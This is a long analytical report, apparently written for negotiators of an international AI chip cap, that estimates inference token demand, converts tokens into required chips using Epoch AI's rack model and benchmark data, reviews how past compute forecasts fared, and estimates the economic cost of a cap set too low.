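The multiplier is much smaller for simpler work. Goldman Sachs describes agents as turning one chatbot request into the equivalent of 10, 20 or 50, and Kindig cites an Anthropic estimate of up to 15 times for systems in which several agents work together. Forecasters need to know which tasks people will hand to agents, because a single average won't be accurate for both travel bookings and software. The largest multipliers also overstate the load on chips, because providers can store the results of processing earlier text and reuse them.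 Providers charge less for these reused tokens.

Agents can also work unattended. A model that writes 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI treats as the slowest speed users will accept, produces about 1 million tokens in an eight-hour day. That equals the average for a Meta employee in the estimate above. An agent that ran day and night would produce 3 million, and one person can run several agents at once. Google has announced an agent, Gemini Spark, that runs 24 hours a day, even when the user's computer is off. Google's internal use of AI developer tools rose from half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 to more than 3 trillion in May, according to Pichai.

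### Separating users, tasks and prices

Growth in the use of Google's Gemini app has come more from heavier use per person than from new users. Between May 2025 and May 2026, its monthly users rose from 400 million to 900 million, a factor of 2.25, while daily requests rose more than sevenfold (Pichai), so the average user made about three times as many requests. Google doesn't report tokens per request for the app. If they doubled in a year, roughly in line with the trend on OpenRouter, the app's total token use would have risen about 14-fold, with new users accounting for a factor of 2.25 and heavier use per person for a factor of about 6.

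The number of users will level off before usage per user does. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2026, up only about 5 percent in three months, while Google's API traffic rose 40 percent in the same quarter (Rijo). Usage per user has no such limit, because an agent's workload doesn't depend on how much a person can read or type.

Falling prices explain part of the growth in both task length and the number of requests, so a forecaster should not multiply by a separate factor for price. API prices fell from about $17 to $2 per million tokens in 18 months. If each 10 percent price cut increases token use by 12 to 18 percent, as Exponential View estimates, lower prices alone could account for 5- to 13-fold growth a year. But much of that growth would come from the longer tasks and additional requests already counted above.

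Customers can also choose weaker models to save money. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent and that customers were moving to cheaper and simpler models. If that continues, token counts could keep rising while the need for chips grows more slowly or falls.

### How supply forecasts have turned out

The AI 2027 compute forecast is the easiest to check because it gives figures for each year. In April 2025, Dean estimated that the world had 10 million H100e and would have 100 million by the end of 2027. He expected chip production to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year and efficiency by a factor of 1.35. He thought limits on high-bandwidth memory and on advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor, would keep production from growing faster.

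Dean forecast 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate of actual sales is about 20 million, so he was 10 percent too low. Part of that accuracy was luck, because two errors nearly canceled out. He put the stock at the end of 2024 at 8.5 million, whereas Epoch AI's figures imply about 6.7 million, and he expected it to a little more than double in 2025, but it tripled.

They will not cancel out for long. Dean's forecast for the end of 2026 is 40 million, about 25 percent below the 53 million that current sales growth suggests and at the bottom of the plausible range of 40 to 60 million. For the world to have only 100 million at the end of 2027, sales growth would have to slow to about 1.4 times next year, from about 2.5 times a year since 2024. These comparisons use chips sold, because Dean's totals add up production. But his 18 million was too high compared with the 12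 to 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025.

Dean's forecast of electricity was further off. He expected AI data centers to need 15 gigawatts in 2025, half of Europe 2031's figure of about 30. The number of chips can't explain a gap that large. Dean assumed 750 watts per H100e, but 30 gigawatts spread over 20 million H100e is 1,500 watts each. Some of the difference may be because the 30 gigawatts include capacity that no chip yet uses. But OpenAI's data centers had about 1,100 watts per H100e at the end of 2025, so Dean was probably also too optimistic about efficiency.

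Longer-range forecasts of power, by contrast, have fallen. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected 435 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. Europe 2031 now forecasts about 370 gigawatts by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It projects that annual growth will fall from around 2.2 times today to 1.25 times by 2031. Chip sales have exceeded the near-term forecast, but that doesn't show the long-term one was too low.

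In 2022, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, predicted a slowdown in the growth of computing used to train the largest models, and said it might already have begun. That computing had grown 600,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, or about 5.3 times a year. CSET argued that this pace could not last because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and it was hard to coordinate so many processors. Yet in 2025 Epoch AI thought that training compute could still grow 5 times a year for another year or two. CSET's summary doesn't give a figure for the slowdown, so the exact error can't be calculated, but fast growth lasted longer than CSET expected. The constraints it identified were real, but companies overcame them for several years by spending more.

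Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to its lead time, the delay between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but a large data center takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Investors would also wait to see returns before paying for the next expansion. On the existing trend, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

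No such slowdown was visible by mid-2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that large cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital expenditures in the first quarter, compared with the $155.1 billion that Epoch AI had projected in February by extending the trend. If the trend continues, spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and exceed $1 trillion in 2027. The lead-time argument may still prove right, since it concerns individual companies and extends to 2035. But over periods of a year or so, extrapolating supply has produced better forecasts than reasoning from bottlenecks.

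### How demand forecasts have turned out

Forecasts of token use have a much worse record. Kindig collected several. In 2023, the consulting firm Tirias Research forecast 20 trillion tokens a year by the end of 2024, and it now estimates that the real figure was 667 trillion. Dell, which sells AI servers, first forecast 1 quadrillion tokens for 2028. By October 2025 it had raised that to 57 quadrillion, and its chief operating officer said, "I'm sure we're wrong." Kindig estimates that the world was already using about 135 quadrillion a year in July 2026.

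Revenue forecasts have sometimes been closer than forecasts of token use, because prices fell as use rose. Dean expected the leading AI company to have annualized revenue of $50 billion by the end of 2026, and Anthropic's $17 billion quarter is equivalent to $68 billion a year. But companies can misjudge revenue too. Anthropic planned for tenfold growth in 2026, and its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter.

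| Forecast | What it predicted | Predicted | Outcome or latest estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supply** | | | | |
| Dean, April 2025 | Chips by the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold | 10% too low |
| Dean, April 2025 | Chips by the end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 53 million (extrapolated) | About 25% too low |
| Dean, April 2025 | Data center power in 2025 | 15 gigawatts | About 30 gigawatts | About 50% too low |
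| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Cloud companies' capital spending, first quarter of 2026 | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion | Less than 1% too low |
| **Demand** | | | | |
| Tirias, 2023 | Tokens a year by the end of 2024 | 20 trillion | 667 trillion | 33 times too low |
| Dell, original | Tokens in 2028 | 1 quadrillion | 135 quadrillion a year by July 2026 | Already 135 times too low |
| Dell, October 2025 | Tokens in 2028 | 57 quadrillion | 135 quadrillion a year by July 2026 | Already 2.4 times too low |
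| Dean, April 2025 | Leading company's annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $50 billion | $68 billion | 26% too low |

Supply is easier to forecast than demand because factories, orders and construction sites are visible a year or more in advance. Demand can change as soon as developers find a new use for a model. Goldman Sachs' lead analyst on the subject said in May 2026 that nobody was talking about agents a year earlier, and his team now expects agents to drive most of the growth to 2030.

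The size of the demand errors is uncertain. Kindig sells stock research and was looking for forecasts that had proved too low, so the collection probably leaves out some that were too high. The comparisons may also mix different counts, because Tirias forecast "token output" while the current totals include input tokens. The errors look smaller under Goldman Sachs' estimate of current use, about 5 quadrillion tokens a month. By that estimate, the world is only now reaching Dell's revised forecast, though still two years early.

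Forecasters can't correct for these errors just by scaling up every estimate, because demand can also fall short of a forecast. Nearly all of these forecasts were made during a boom in which new uses kept appearing. Anyone who expected Google's 20-fold traffic growth in October 2025 to continue would have overestimated the next May's traffic by a factor of more than two. If a forecast of need were too high by that much, a cap with an intended headroom of 1 would have an actual headroom of more than 2.

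## Turning forecast tokens into a number of chips

A negotiator converts a token forecast into a number of chips by dividing it by the number of tokens that one chip can produce each second. In a model that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the same chips produce 40 times as many tokens per second with short prompts as with long ones. Rates measured in tests on real hardware have been far below the model's rate for short prompts.

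### How Epoch AI models a rack of chips

In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips could generate if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an open model that uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for each token. Epoch assumed that the chips sit in GB200 and GB300 racks of 72, that each user receives at least 35 tokens a second, and that each request has a prompt of 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens and a reply of 1,000.

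A rack has to do arithmetic and move data to and from memory, and it can largely do both at once. Epoch AI therefore takes the time for each stage to be whichever of the two is longer. When the rack reads prompts (prefill), the arithmetic takes longer:

Prefill time = L × B × (2N ÷ F4 + A ÷ F8), where A = 2 × (k + v) × C × H × Y

- L is the number of tokens in the prompt, and B is the batch size, meaning the number of users the rack serves together.
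- N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. Each one requires a multiplication and an addition, hence the 2.
- A is the number of operations per token for attention, the step that compares a token with the earlier ones. It depends on the context length C, the number of layers Y, the number of parallel comparisons in each layer H (the "heads"), and the lengths k and v of the two lists of numbers, called keys and values, that each head uses for a token.
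- F4 and F8 are the rack's operations per second at 4-bit and 8-bit precision.

For a GB200 rack and 8,000-token prompts, this comes to about 1 millisecond per user. Arithmetic with the parameters takes 0.7 milliseconds, and attention takes most of the rest.

When the rack writes replies (decode), moving data takes longer:

Decode time per token = (W + K × B) ÷ M, where K = d × Y × p × C

- W is the size of the model's parameters in memory, 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each.
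- K is the size of one user's conversation record, about 280 megabytes at this length. It depends on the number of values d that each layer keeps per token and the bytes p that each value occupies.
- M is the rack's memory bandwidth, 576 terabytes per second.

Writing 1,000 tokens for every user in the batch therefore takes 868 + 0.5B milliseconds. Fetching the parameters takes 868 of those milliseconds, however many users share the batch.

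Operators can also read the next batch's prompts while the current batch waits for memory. A full cycle then takes 1.5B milliseconds for all the arithmetic or 869 + 0.5B milliseconds for all the data movement, whichever is longer. Output per second is 1,000 × B divided by the cycle time in seconds, so a rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second with 100 users and about 667,000 with 869. Beyond 869 users, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users makes everyone wait longer without raising output.

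Epoch AI also includes speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. This roughly triples the speed of writing when memory is the limit, but it raises total output only by a factor of 1.6 to 2 because it doesn't speed up reading.

### Calibration and results

Real racks fall short of their specifications, so Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's design. The runs came from InferenceX, a public benchmark in which the research firm SemiAnalysis times models on real chips. In the best fit, chips achieved 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections cut the estimate for a GB200 rack with 8,000-token prompts from about 640,000 output tokens a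 second to 400,000.

Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025. Together they provided 8 million H100e, roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The last two columns of the table divide Epoch AI's totals by those numbers.

| Prompt length | Output tokens per second, all chips | Per Blackwell chip | Per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 5,900 | 2,500 |
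| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1,800 | 750 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 150 | 63 |

The calibration is weakest for full racks, because the largest tests used far fewer chips than a full rack holds. Before the corrections, the model overestimated the test results by a factor of five on average, though the error was smaller at high throughput.

### Why long prompts cut output fortyfold

A 128,000-token prompt is 16 times as long as an 8,000-token one, so arithmetic with the parameters takes 16 times as long, or about 11 milliseconds per user. Attention takes about 256 times as long, rising from 0.2 or 0.3 milliseconds to between 50 and 80, because there are 16 times as many tokens and the rack compares each with up to 16 times as many others. Reading one prompt then takes 60 to 90 milliseconds instead of 1, and the user still gets only 1,000 tokens of output. Total output falls about fortyfold, which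 is less than the 60- to 90-fold rise in reading time, because the arithmetic for writing grows roughly in proportion to the context.

The gap is much smaller if we count input tokens as well as output tokens. At the longer length, the rack processes 128 input tokens for each output token, instead of 8. Its output falls fortyfold, but the total number of tokens it processes falls only by a factor of about 2.8. Most published forecasts count input and output together, so a negotiator has to estimate the ratio between them before using any figure for output per chip.

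The model also treats every request as new, although providers can reuse earlier processing when an agent sends the same text again. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes 393 recorded sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, in which the median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts the reusable share of the input above 95 percent.

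With 95 percent reuse, reading a 128,000-token prompt takes about 5 milliseconds by the same arithmetic. Memory then becomes the limit again, because the rack still has to fetch the whole record for every token it writes. The rack also has to store each record between steps. At this length a record takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, so a GB200 rack has room for roughly 2,900 alongside the parameters. When there isn't enough room, reuse falls. In one test by Quilici and colleagues, B200 chips serving 196 sessions had only 73 percent of the input in fast memory and almost 20 percent in slower memory.

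Measured results suggest that reuse removes much of the fortyfold penalty. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72* reports that each chip processed about 65,000 tokens a second on agentic coding while giving each user 100 tokens a second. The 65,000 figure appears to include input tokens, since SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives costs for the same test per million total tokens. The median request in the DeepSeek tests had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, which implies about 300 output tokens a second per chip. This estimate is crude because it relies on medians, but it is twice Epoch AI's figure for 128,000-token prompts, even though DeepSeek V4 Pro is a larger model and the users got faster service.

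### A formula for the number of chips

The conversion can be written in one line:

Chips needed = peak tokens per second ÷ (tokens per chip per second × utilization × share of chips serving customers)

Peak tokens per second is the output users want in the busiest hour. Tokens per chip per second is the rate at which a fully loaded chip produces output for a stated model, context length and speed of service. Utilization is the fraction of that rate operators can plan on at the peak, after allowing for breakdowns, uneven loads and a reserve. The last term covers chips used for anything other than serving customers.

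Exponential View estimates that the world uses about 5 billion tokens a second. If users send eight tokens for each one they receive, somewhat more than 500 million of those are output tokens. This example starts from an average of 500 million output tokens a second. Its next three inputs are illustrative guesses: the peak is twice the average, utilization is 70 percent, and half of all chips serve customers.

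| Prompt length | Tokens per H100e per second | Chips serving customers | Total chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2,500 | 0.6 million H100e | 1.1 million H100e |
| 25,000 | 750 | 1.9 million H100e | 3.8 million H100e |
| 128,000 | 63 | 23 million H100e | 46 million H100e |

The chips needed are a small fraction of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 if prompts are short, but more than twice that number if prompts are long and nothing is reused. If the forecast's 5 billion tokens included both input and output, the total would be about 1.3 million H100e at 8,000 tokens and 3.5 million at 128,000.

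The short-prompt answer is almost certainly too low. It implies that about 4 or 5 percent of the chips operating at the end of 2025 could have run the world's language models at peak demand. Yet Epoch AI reports that rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in 2026 because supply was tight.

Benchmark results give a much higher estimate. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* lists 255 output tokens a second for a B200 chip running DeepSeek V4 Pro with 8,000-token prompts, about one twenty-second of Epoch AI's rate for a GB200 chip. At that rate, the same demand would occupy around 13 million H100e. That is too high, because it is close to the entire stock then operating, and a large part of that stock was doing other work. The test used a larger model and gave each user 75 tokens a second, and software has improved since SemiAnalysis ran it in June. The true figure for 2026 probably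 lies between 0.6 million and 13 million, and public data can't narrow it much further. A government negotiating a cap could ask providers for their actual output per chip, which would improve the estimate more than any refinement of the model.

### Model size and speed of service

Larger models need more chips for each token. The leading companies don't publish their models' sizes, but prices offer a clue. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half of its price as gross margin, while Moonshot sells K2.6 close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to serve, and serving all the forecast tokens with it would take roughly four times as many chips as the table shows.

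Models have also grown since Epoch AI made its estimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, about 50% more than K2.6. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, too many to fit on a single B200 server. Quilici and colleagues put it in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models.

Cheap models need fewer chips per token. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports an Epoch AI estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon be running, an upper bound that assumes they use cheap models. A negotiator should therefore divide demand into at least two or three classes of model and calculate the number of chips needed for each.

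Speed matters about as much as size. In SemiAnalysis' tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 racks, output per chip fell from about 65,000 tokens a second to 19,000 when each user's speed rose from 100 to 150 tokens a second, and to 3,000 at 200. Doubling the speed of every agent would therefore have taken more than 20 times as many chips. Output falls because faster service means smaller batches, so the chips fetch the same parameters for fewer users. The definition of need has to include a speed as well as a price and a model quality, or companies could justify almost any number of chips by promising faster replies.

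### Peak load and idle reserve

A provider can't generate tokens before users request them, so it needs enough chips for its busiest hour. Anthropic has offered incentives to use its models outside peak hours, which suggests that its load varies a lot over the day. If the peak is three times the average instead of twice, the number of chips in the example rises by half.

Some of this demand, such as large batch jobs and long-running agents, doesn't need an instant reply, so providers can run it at night. Counting only urgent requests toward the peak would reduce the number of chips needed. It would also leave fewer chips idle in the quiet hours, when an operator could otherwise use them for training.

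Utilization at the peak is unlikely to reach 100 percent. Operators keep spare machines for failures, and traffic spreads unevenly among racks. In Epoch AI's uncorrected model, a rack with 100 users generates only a sixth as many tokens as one with 869, although its chips are running the whole time. Small providers and countries with little traffic will have more trouble filling their batches, so they may need more chips per token than a large American cloud company. Agents also cause bursts of traffic. In 44 percent of the sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, the main agent launched subagents, which can start several new conversations at once.

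### Who uses the world's chips

Even the largest AI developers use less of the world's capacity than their prominence suggests. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, which it calls tentative, are below. The percentages assume that 16 million H100e were operating.

| User | Operating capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million H100e | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | At least 6% |
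| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | 4% |
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million | 12% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 1 million | 6% |
| Everyone else | About 10 million | About 60% |

Google owned about 4 million operating H100e, but roughly half went to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. Meta owned about 2.3 million, including some not yet installed. According to outside estimates from mid-2025, about half of Meta's capacity ran recommender systems, which choose posts and advertisements. Smaller language model companies, providers of open models, and work on images, biology and robotics account for much of the rest.

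The division of capacity among companies is changing quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of operating capacity. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies start with 20 percent and grow a third faster than the world, they will have about 80 percent within five years. Anthropic has since rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100e.

Recommender systems matter for a cap because they use a lot of inference that no token forecast includes. Dividing by the share of chips serving customers is meant to cover such uses, but it works only if they grow in proportion to demand for tokens. In the example, the short-prompt row leaves 0.6 million H100e for everything else, which is probably less than Meta's recommender systems use alone. The long-prompt row leaves 23 million, even though longer conversations with coding agents don't increase the number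 of chips needed for advertising. When the forecast assumes conditions far from today's, it's safer to set the share to 1 and add a separate allowance for each of the other permitted uses.

That allowance shouldn't equal the 10 million H100e in the bottom row, because part of that capacity already serves language models. A worldwide token count includes those models' output, so adding all 10 million would count the same demand twice.

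*Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to neither inference nor training runs. If an agreement restricts capabilities R&D, the chips now used for it can serve customers instead. A negotiator who assumed that the share of chips serving customers would stay the same would build that research capacity into the cap as safety slack.

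### Efficiency gains

Each chip will keep producing more tokens as hardware, software and models improve. The simplest approach is to treat these improvements as a single multiplier on output per H100e, expressed as a range.

Most of the evidence comes from prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses benchmark scores and past prices to fit a trend in the cost of reaching a given score in science, mathematics or software engineering. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Exponential View estimates a 90 percent fall in 18 months, or a factor of 4.6 a year.

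These figures overstate the saving in chips. Prices also fall when providers accept lower margins or when computing power gets cheaper, and neither reduces the number of H100e that a task requires. Computing power per dollar has historically improved by about 30 percent a year. Dividing out that improvement reduces a factor of 4.6 to about 3.5, and a factor of 9 to about 7.

At the low end, better-balanced chips alone gave about 1.8 times as much inference per unit of computing speed in a year, according to Li's figures. Software can quickly add to that gain, though it sometimes makes the service worse for users. Quilici and colleagues describe a scheduling change that raised output by 141 percent but lengthened the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

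The 30-fold gain for Vera Rubin is a poor basis for the range because Nvidia measured it at 160 tokens a second per user, and at speeds like that older racks produce far fewer tokens in total than they do at lower speeds.

For a fixed level of ability, a multiplier of 1.8 to 7 a year seems reasonable, with 3.5 as a middle value. If demand stayed the same, the 23 million H100e serving customers in the long-prompt example would fall to between 3 million and 13 million after one year. That range suits an agreement like MIRI's draft, under which models would stop improving much. Under Plan A, customers would keep moving to better models, which may also be larger, so a negotiator should allow for a multiplier of 1 or less.

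## Estimating the economic cost of a cap set too low

When demand for inference exceeds what the capped supply of chips can serve, providers can't add more, so they have to turn some users away, usually by raising prices. Users first drop the tasks that were barely worth the old price. Some move to smaller models. The rest pay more for the same service, and the extra money goes to the owners of existing chips, whose costs haven't changed.

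When a cap set too low raises prices, only part of what users lose is a cost to the economy as a whole. If a law firm pays $200 for work that used to cost $100, the extra $100 is a transfer from the firm to the chip owner. But if a student gives up a service that cost $10 to provide and was worth $15 to her, the economy loses $5 of value. Estimates of the cost of a shortfall have to separate transfers from lost value, because the transfers are often much larger.

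### A worked example

Both amounts depend on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1 percent. Suppose the elasticity is the same at every price and users want twice as much inference as the cap allows, so that headroom is 0.5. The price has to rise until demand fits under the cap:

New price ÷ old price = (1 ÷ headroom)^(1 ÷ elasticity) = 2^(1 ÷ elasticity)

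If a cap halves the use of inference and the elasticity of demand is 1, the price doubles. The lost surplus is the value users would have gotten from the missing half, minus the cost of supplying it. When use is a fraction q of its uncapped level, the next unit is worth 1/q times the old price. Adding up those values from q = 0.5 to q = 1 gives the natural logarithm of 2, so the missing half is worth 69 percent of what users would have spent without a cap. If the old price just covered a constant cost per unit, supplying that half would have cost 50 percent of that spending. The lost surplus is therefore 19 percent of uncapped spending. Chip owners sell half as much at twice the price, so their revenue stays the same while their costs halve, and they make a scarcity profit equal to half of uncapped spending.

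| Elasticity | New price, compared with the old | Lost surplus, share of uncapped spending | Scarcity profit, share of uncapped spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 50% | 150% |
| 1 | 2 times | 19% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 9% | 21% |

Customers were spending $175 billion a year on generative AI in mid-2026. At that level, the middle row gives a loss of about $34 billion and a transfer of about $88 billion a year. Free services and companies' use of their own models would add to both.

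Small shortfalls cost much less, because the uses dropped first are worth little more than they cost. At an elasticity of 1, the lost surplus is 0.5 percent of uncapped spending when headroom is 0.9, 2.3 percent when it is 0.8, and 64 percent when it is 0.25.

The transfer is still a loss to the buyers who pay it. At a headroom of 0.5, a country that owns no chips and buys all its inference abroad would bear both amounts, which total 69 percent of what it used to spend. Governments could keep the scarcity profit for the public by auctioning permits. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, the economics supplement to Plan A describes a cap-and-trade system that would capture a large share of the gains from AI in this way. The newsletter also reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that permit revenue alone could pay for a larger welfare state.

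The example assumes that prices decide who gets served. If providers instead kept the old price and turned away half of all requests at random, they would reject valuable uses as often as trivial ones. At an elasticity of 2, the lost surplus would rise from 9 to 50 percent of uncapped spending. At an elasticity of 1 or less, the formula gives the uncapped market an infinite total value, which suggests that the formula works only for moderate shortfalls.

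Assuming a constant supply cost is another simplification. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models how replies slow down and systems become less stable as a provider approaches full capacity. In this model, the congestion cost of one more token is ten times its minimum when the provider is using 90 percent of its capacity, and 100 times at 99 percent. Slower service would therefore start to harm users before demand reached the cap.

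### How strongly users respond to prices

Recent estimates of the elasticity cluster around 1. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary short-run elasticities just above 1. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by the newsletter writer whoisnnamdi, puts the figure for OpenRouter at almost exactly 1, though price explains only 18 percent of the variation in token volumes within a model. Exponential View estimates that a 10 percent price cut raises token use by 12 to 18 percent, which is equivalent to an elasticity of 1.1 to 1.6.

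*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student study, gives a lower figure. Lisk grouped models into 20 products by company and price tier and followed them for 27 weeks. The average elasticity was 0.78, but it rose to 1.10 when Lisk assumed a smaller total market.

These last two figures apply when one product's price changes and its rivals' prices don't, so many customers switch. A cap would raise the price of nearly every model at once, so total use should fall by less. Lisk doesn't report a market-wide elasticity, but the study's equation implies one. With an estimated price coefficient of –0.211 and half of the market assumed to lie outside OpenRouter, a 10 percent rise in every price on the platform would reduce its traffic by only about 1 percent. An elasticity that low can't hold for large increases, since prices would have to rise several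 hundredfold to halve use. But it suggests that the elasticity of demand under a cap could be well below 1 at first.

Deep discounts in the summer of 2026 show how hard it is to separate new demand from switching. From late July to mid-August, OpenRouter customers could buy two new OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, at effective discounts of 60 and 90 percent for most of that period. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6 times for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna. If the discounts caused all of this growth, the elasticities would be about 1.9 and 1.1. But both models had launched less than three weeks before the discounts began, so their use would probably have grown anyway.

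OpenRouter also calculates that about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies. That doesn't show how much of the use was new, because a gain for some models lowers the share of others even if no one switches. Other companies' traffic rose slowly during this period, although it might have risen faster without the discounts.

Almost all of this evidence comes from software developers, and much of it from periods when prices were falling. A company that has built its work around agents may be slow to give them up when prices rise. For a market-wide cap, a range of 0.5 to 2 with a middle value of 1 seems reasonable, and the lower half is more likely in the first year.

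### The 2026 chip shortage

The shortage of 2026 shows how the industry behaves when it can't get enough chips. In 2024 and 2025, electricity was the most common limit on new AI capacity. By May 2026, chip production had replaced it, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what it could produce. Memory was also short, and the price of some types rose by more than 600 percent during 2025.

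The 30 percent rise in chip rental prices that Epoch AI reported in May gives a rough measure of the shortfall. If prices would have stayed level without a shortage, an elasticity of 1 implies headroom of 0.77 (1 ÷ 1.3) and a lost surplus of about 3 percent of uncapped spending. The loss is about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 5 percent with an elasticity of 2.

The true loss could be higher, because rental prices would normally have fallen and because companies also rationed access in ways that don't show up in prices. CNAS lists the companies' options as tighter usage limits, higher prices, less research, smaller models and a lower-quality product. Anthropic's peak-hour limits are an example of tighter usage limits.

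But customers buy tokens rather than chip-hours, and better software held down the cost of tokens. OpenAI used its GPT-5.6 Sol model to rewrite the low-level code that runs on its chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. Sol's experiments also raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent.

Owners of existing chips did well. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. That is more than it spent on all its computing in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium.

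Some of the buyers least able to pay may do more valuable work than buyers who can pay more. CNAS warns that rising costs could price out academic researchers. Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives researchers access to computing, in a year when companies were investing about 23,000 times that amount in AI. The elasticity example counts a use as valuable only if someone can pay for it, so it understates the cost of losing research that mostly benefits people other than the buyer.

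Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Tokenomics* suggests that customers' move to cheaper models may partly explain a recent fall in an index of spending on language models. The move could go much further because, as Willison notes, Google's cheapest Gemini 4 model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, costs 15 times as much as Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna.

### Why a legal cap differs from a shortage

Without a cap, high prices end a chip shortage by paying for new factories. TSMC needs two to four years to build one, and its chief executive expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027. The head of the memory maker SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. Under a cap, high prices could pay for better software and more efficient models but not for more chips, unless the agreement let high prices trigger an increase in the cap.

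Supply also kept growing during the shortage. The world's stock of AI chips was on course to grow about 2.7 times in 2026, but demand was growing faster. If a fixed cap started with a headroom of 1 and the need grew 2.7 times in a year, headroom would fall to 0.37. At an elasticity of 1, the lost surplus would be about 36 percent of uncapped spending, more than ten times the rough estimate for 2026.

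A lasting cap differs from a temporary shortage in some ways that make it less costly. Users may keep paying high prices for a while if they expect a shortage to pass, but they will redesign their work around smaller models if they expect a cap to last. Demand therefore becomes more elastic over time, so a given shortfall raises prices less.

A cap would also free factories to make other products. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that prices have climbed in industries that supply data centers, including memory chips. CNAS cites forecasts that expensive memory would shrink the personal computer market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent in 2026. By holding down purchases of AI chips, a cap would ease memory prices for buyers of these devices, a benefit that the elasticity example leaves out.

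### What the GDP estimates measure

Most of the well-known figures on AI and the economy are about building data centers, not the value of what data centers produce. The St. Louis Fed estimates that AI-related investment contributed about 1 percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40 percent of the total (Epoch AI), which makes a cap on chips look very expensive.

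A simulation by the economist Jason Furman in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) gives a much smaller number. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with one in which data center investment stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra investment had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Furman assumes that three quarters of the money went to imports, mainly computers, which add to the GDP of the countries that make them. The boom also pushed up interest rates, which held back housing and other investment. Including the rise in share prices that came with the boom brings the total effect to about 0.6 percent of GDP, or roughly $200 billion a year.

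The St. Louis Fed's figure covers an earlier period, and it probably counts the investment without subtracting imports. Furman's approach is the better guide to a cap's effect on US output. Taiwan, South Korea and other countries that make the equipment would bear some of the cost that the simulation leaves out.

If the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, the model predicts US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. A cap that froze the stock of chips would have a similar effect on construction, though owners would still buy replacements. Furman cautions that this is only one model, and it assumes booms and busts have equal and opposite effects.

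A bust could do more than reverse the boom's gains, because so much of the construction depends on borrowed money. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that planned US projects would require about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year. Builders increasingly finance them with leases, project debt and private credit. If a cap took effect halfway through, lenders could be left with buildings that no one is allowed to fill with chips, while the owners of data centers already running would profit from the shortage of computing power.

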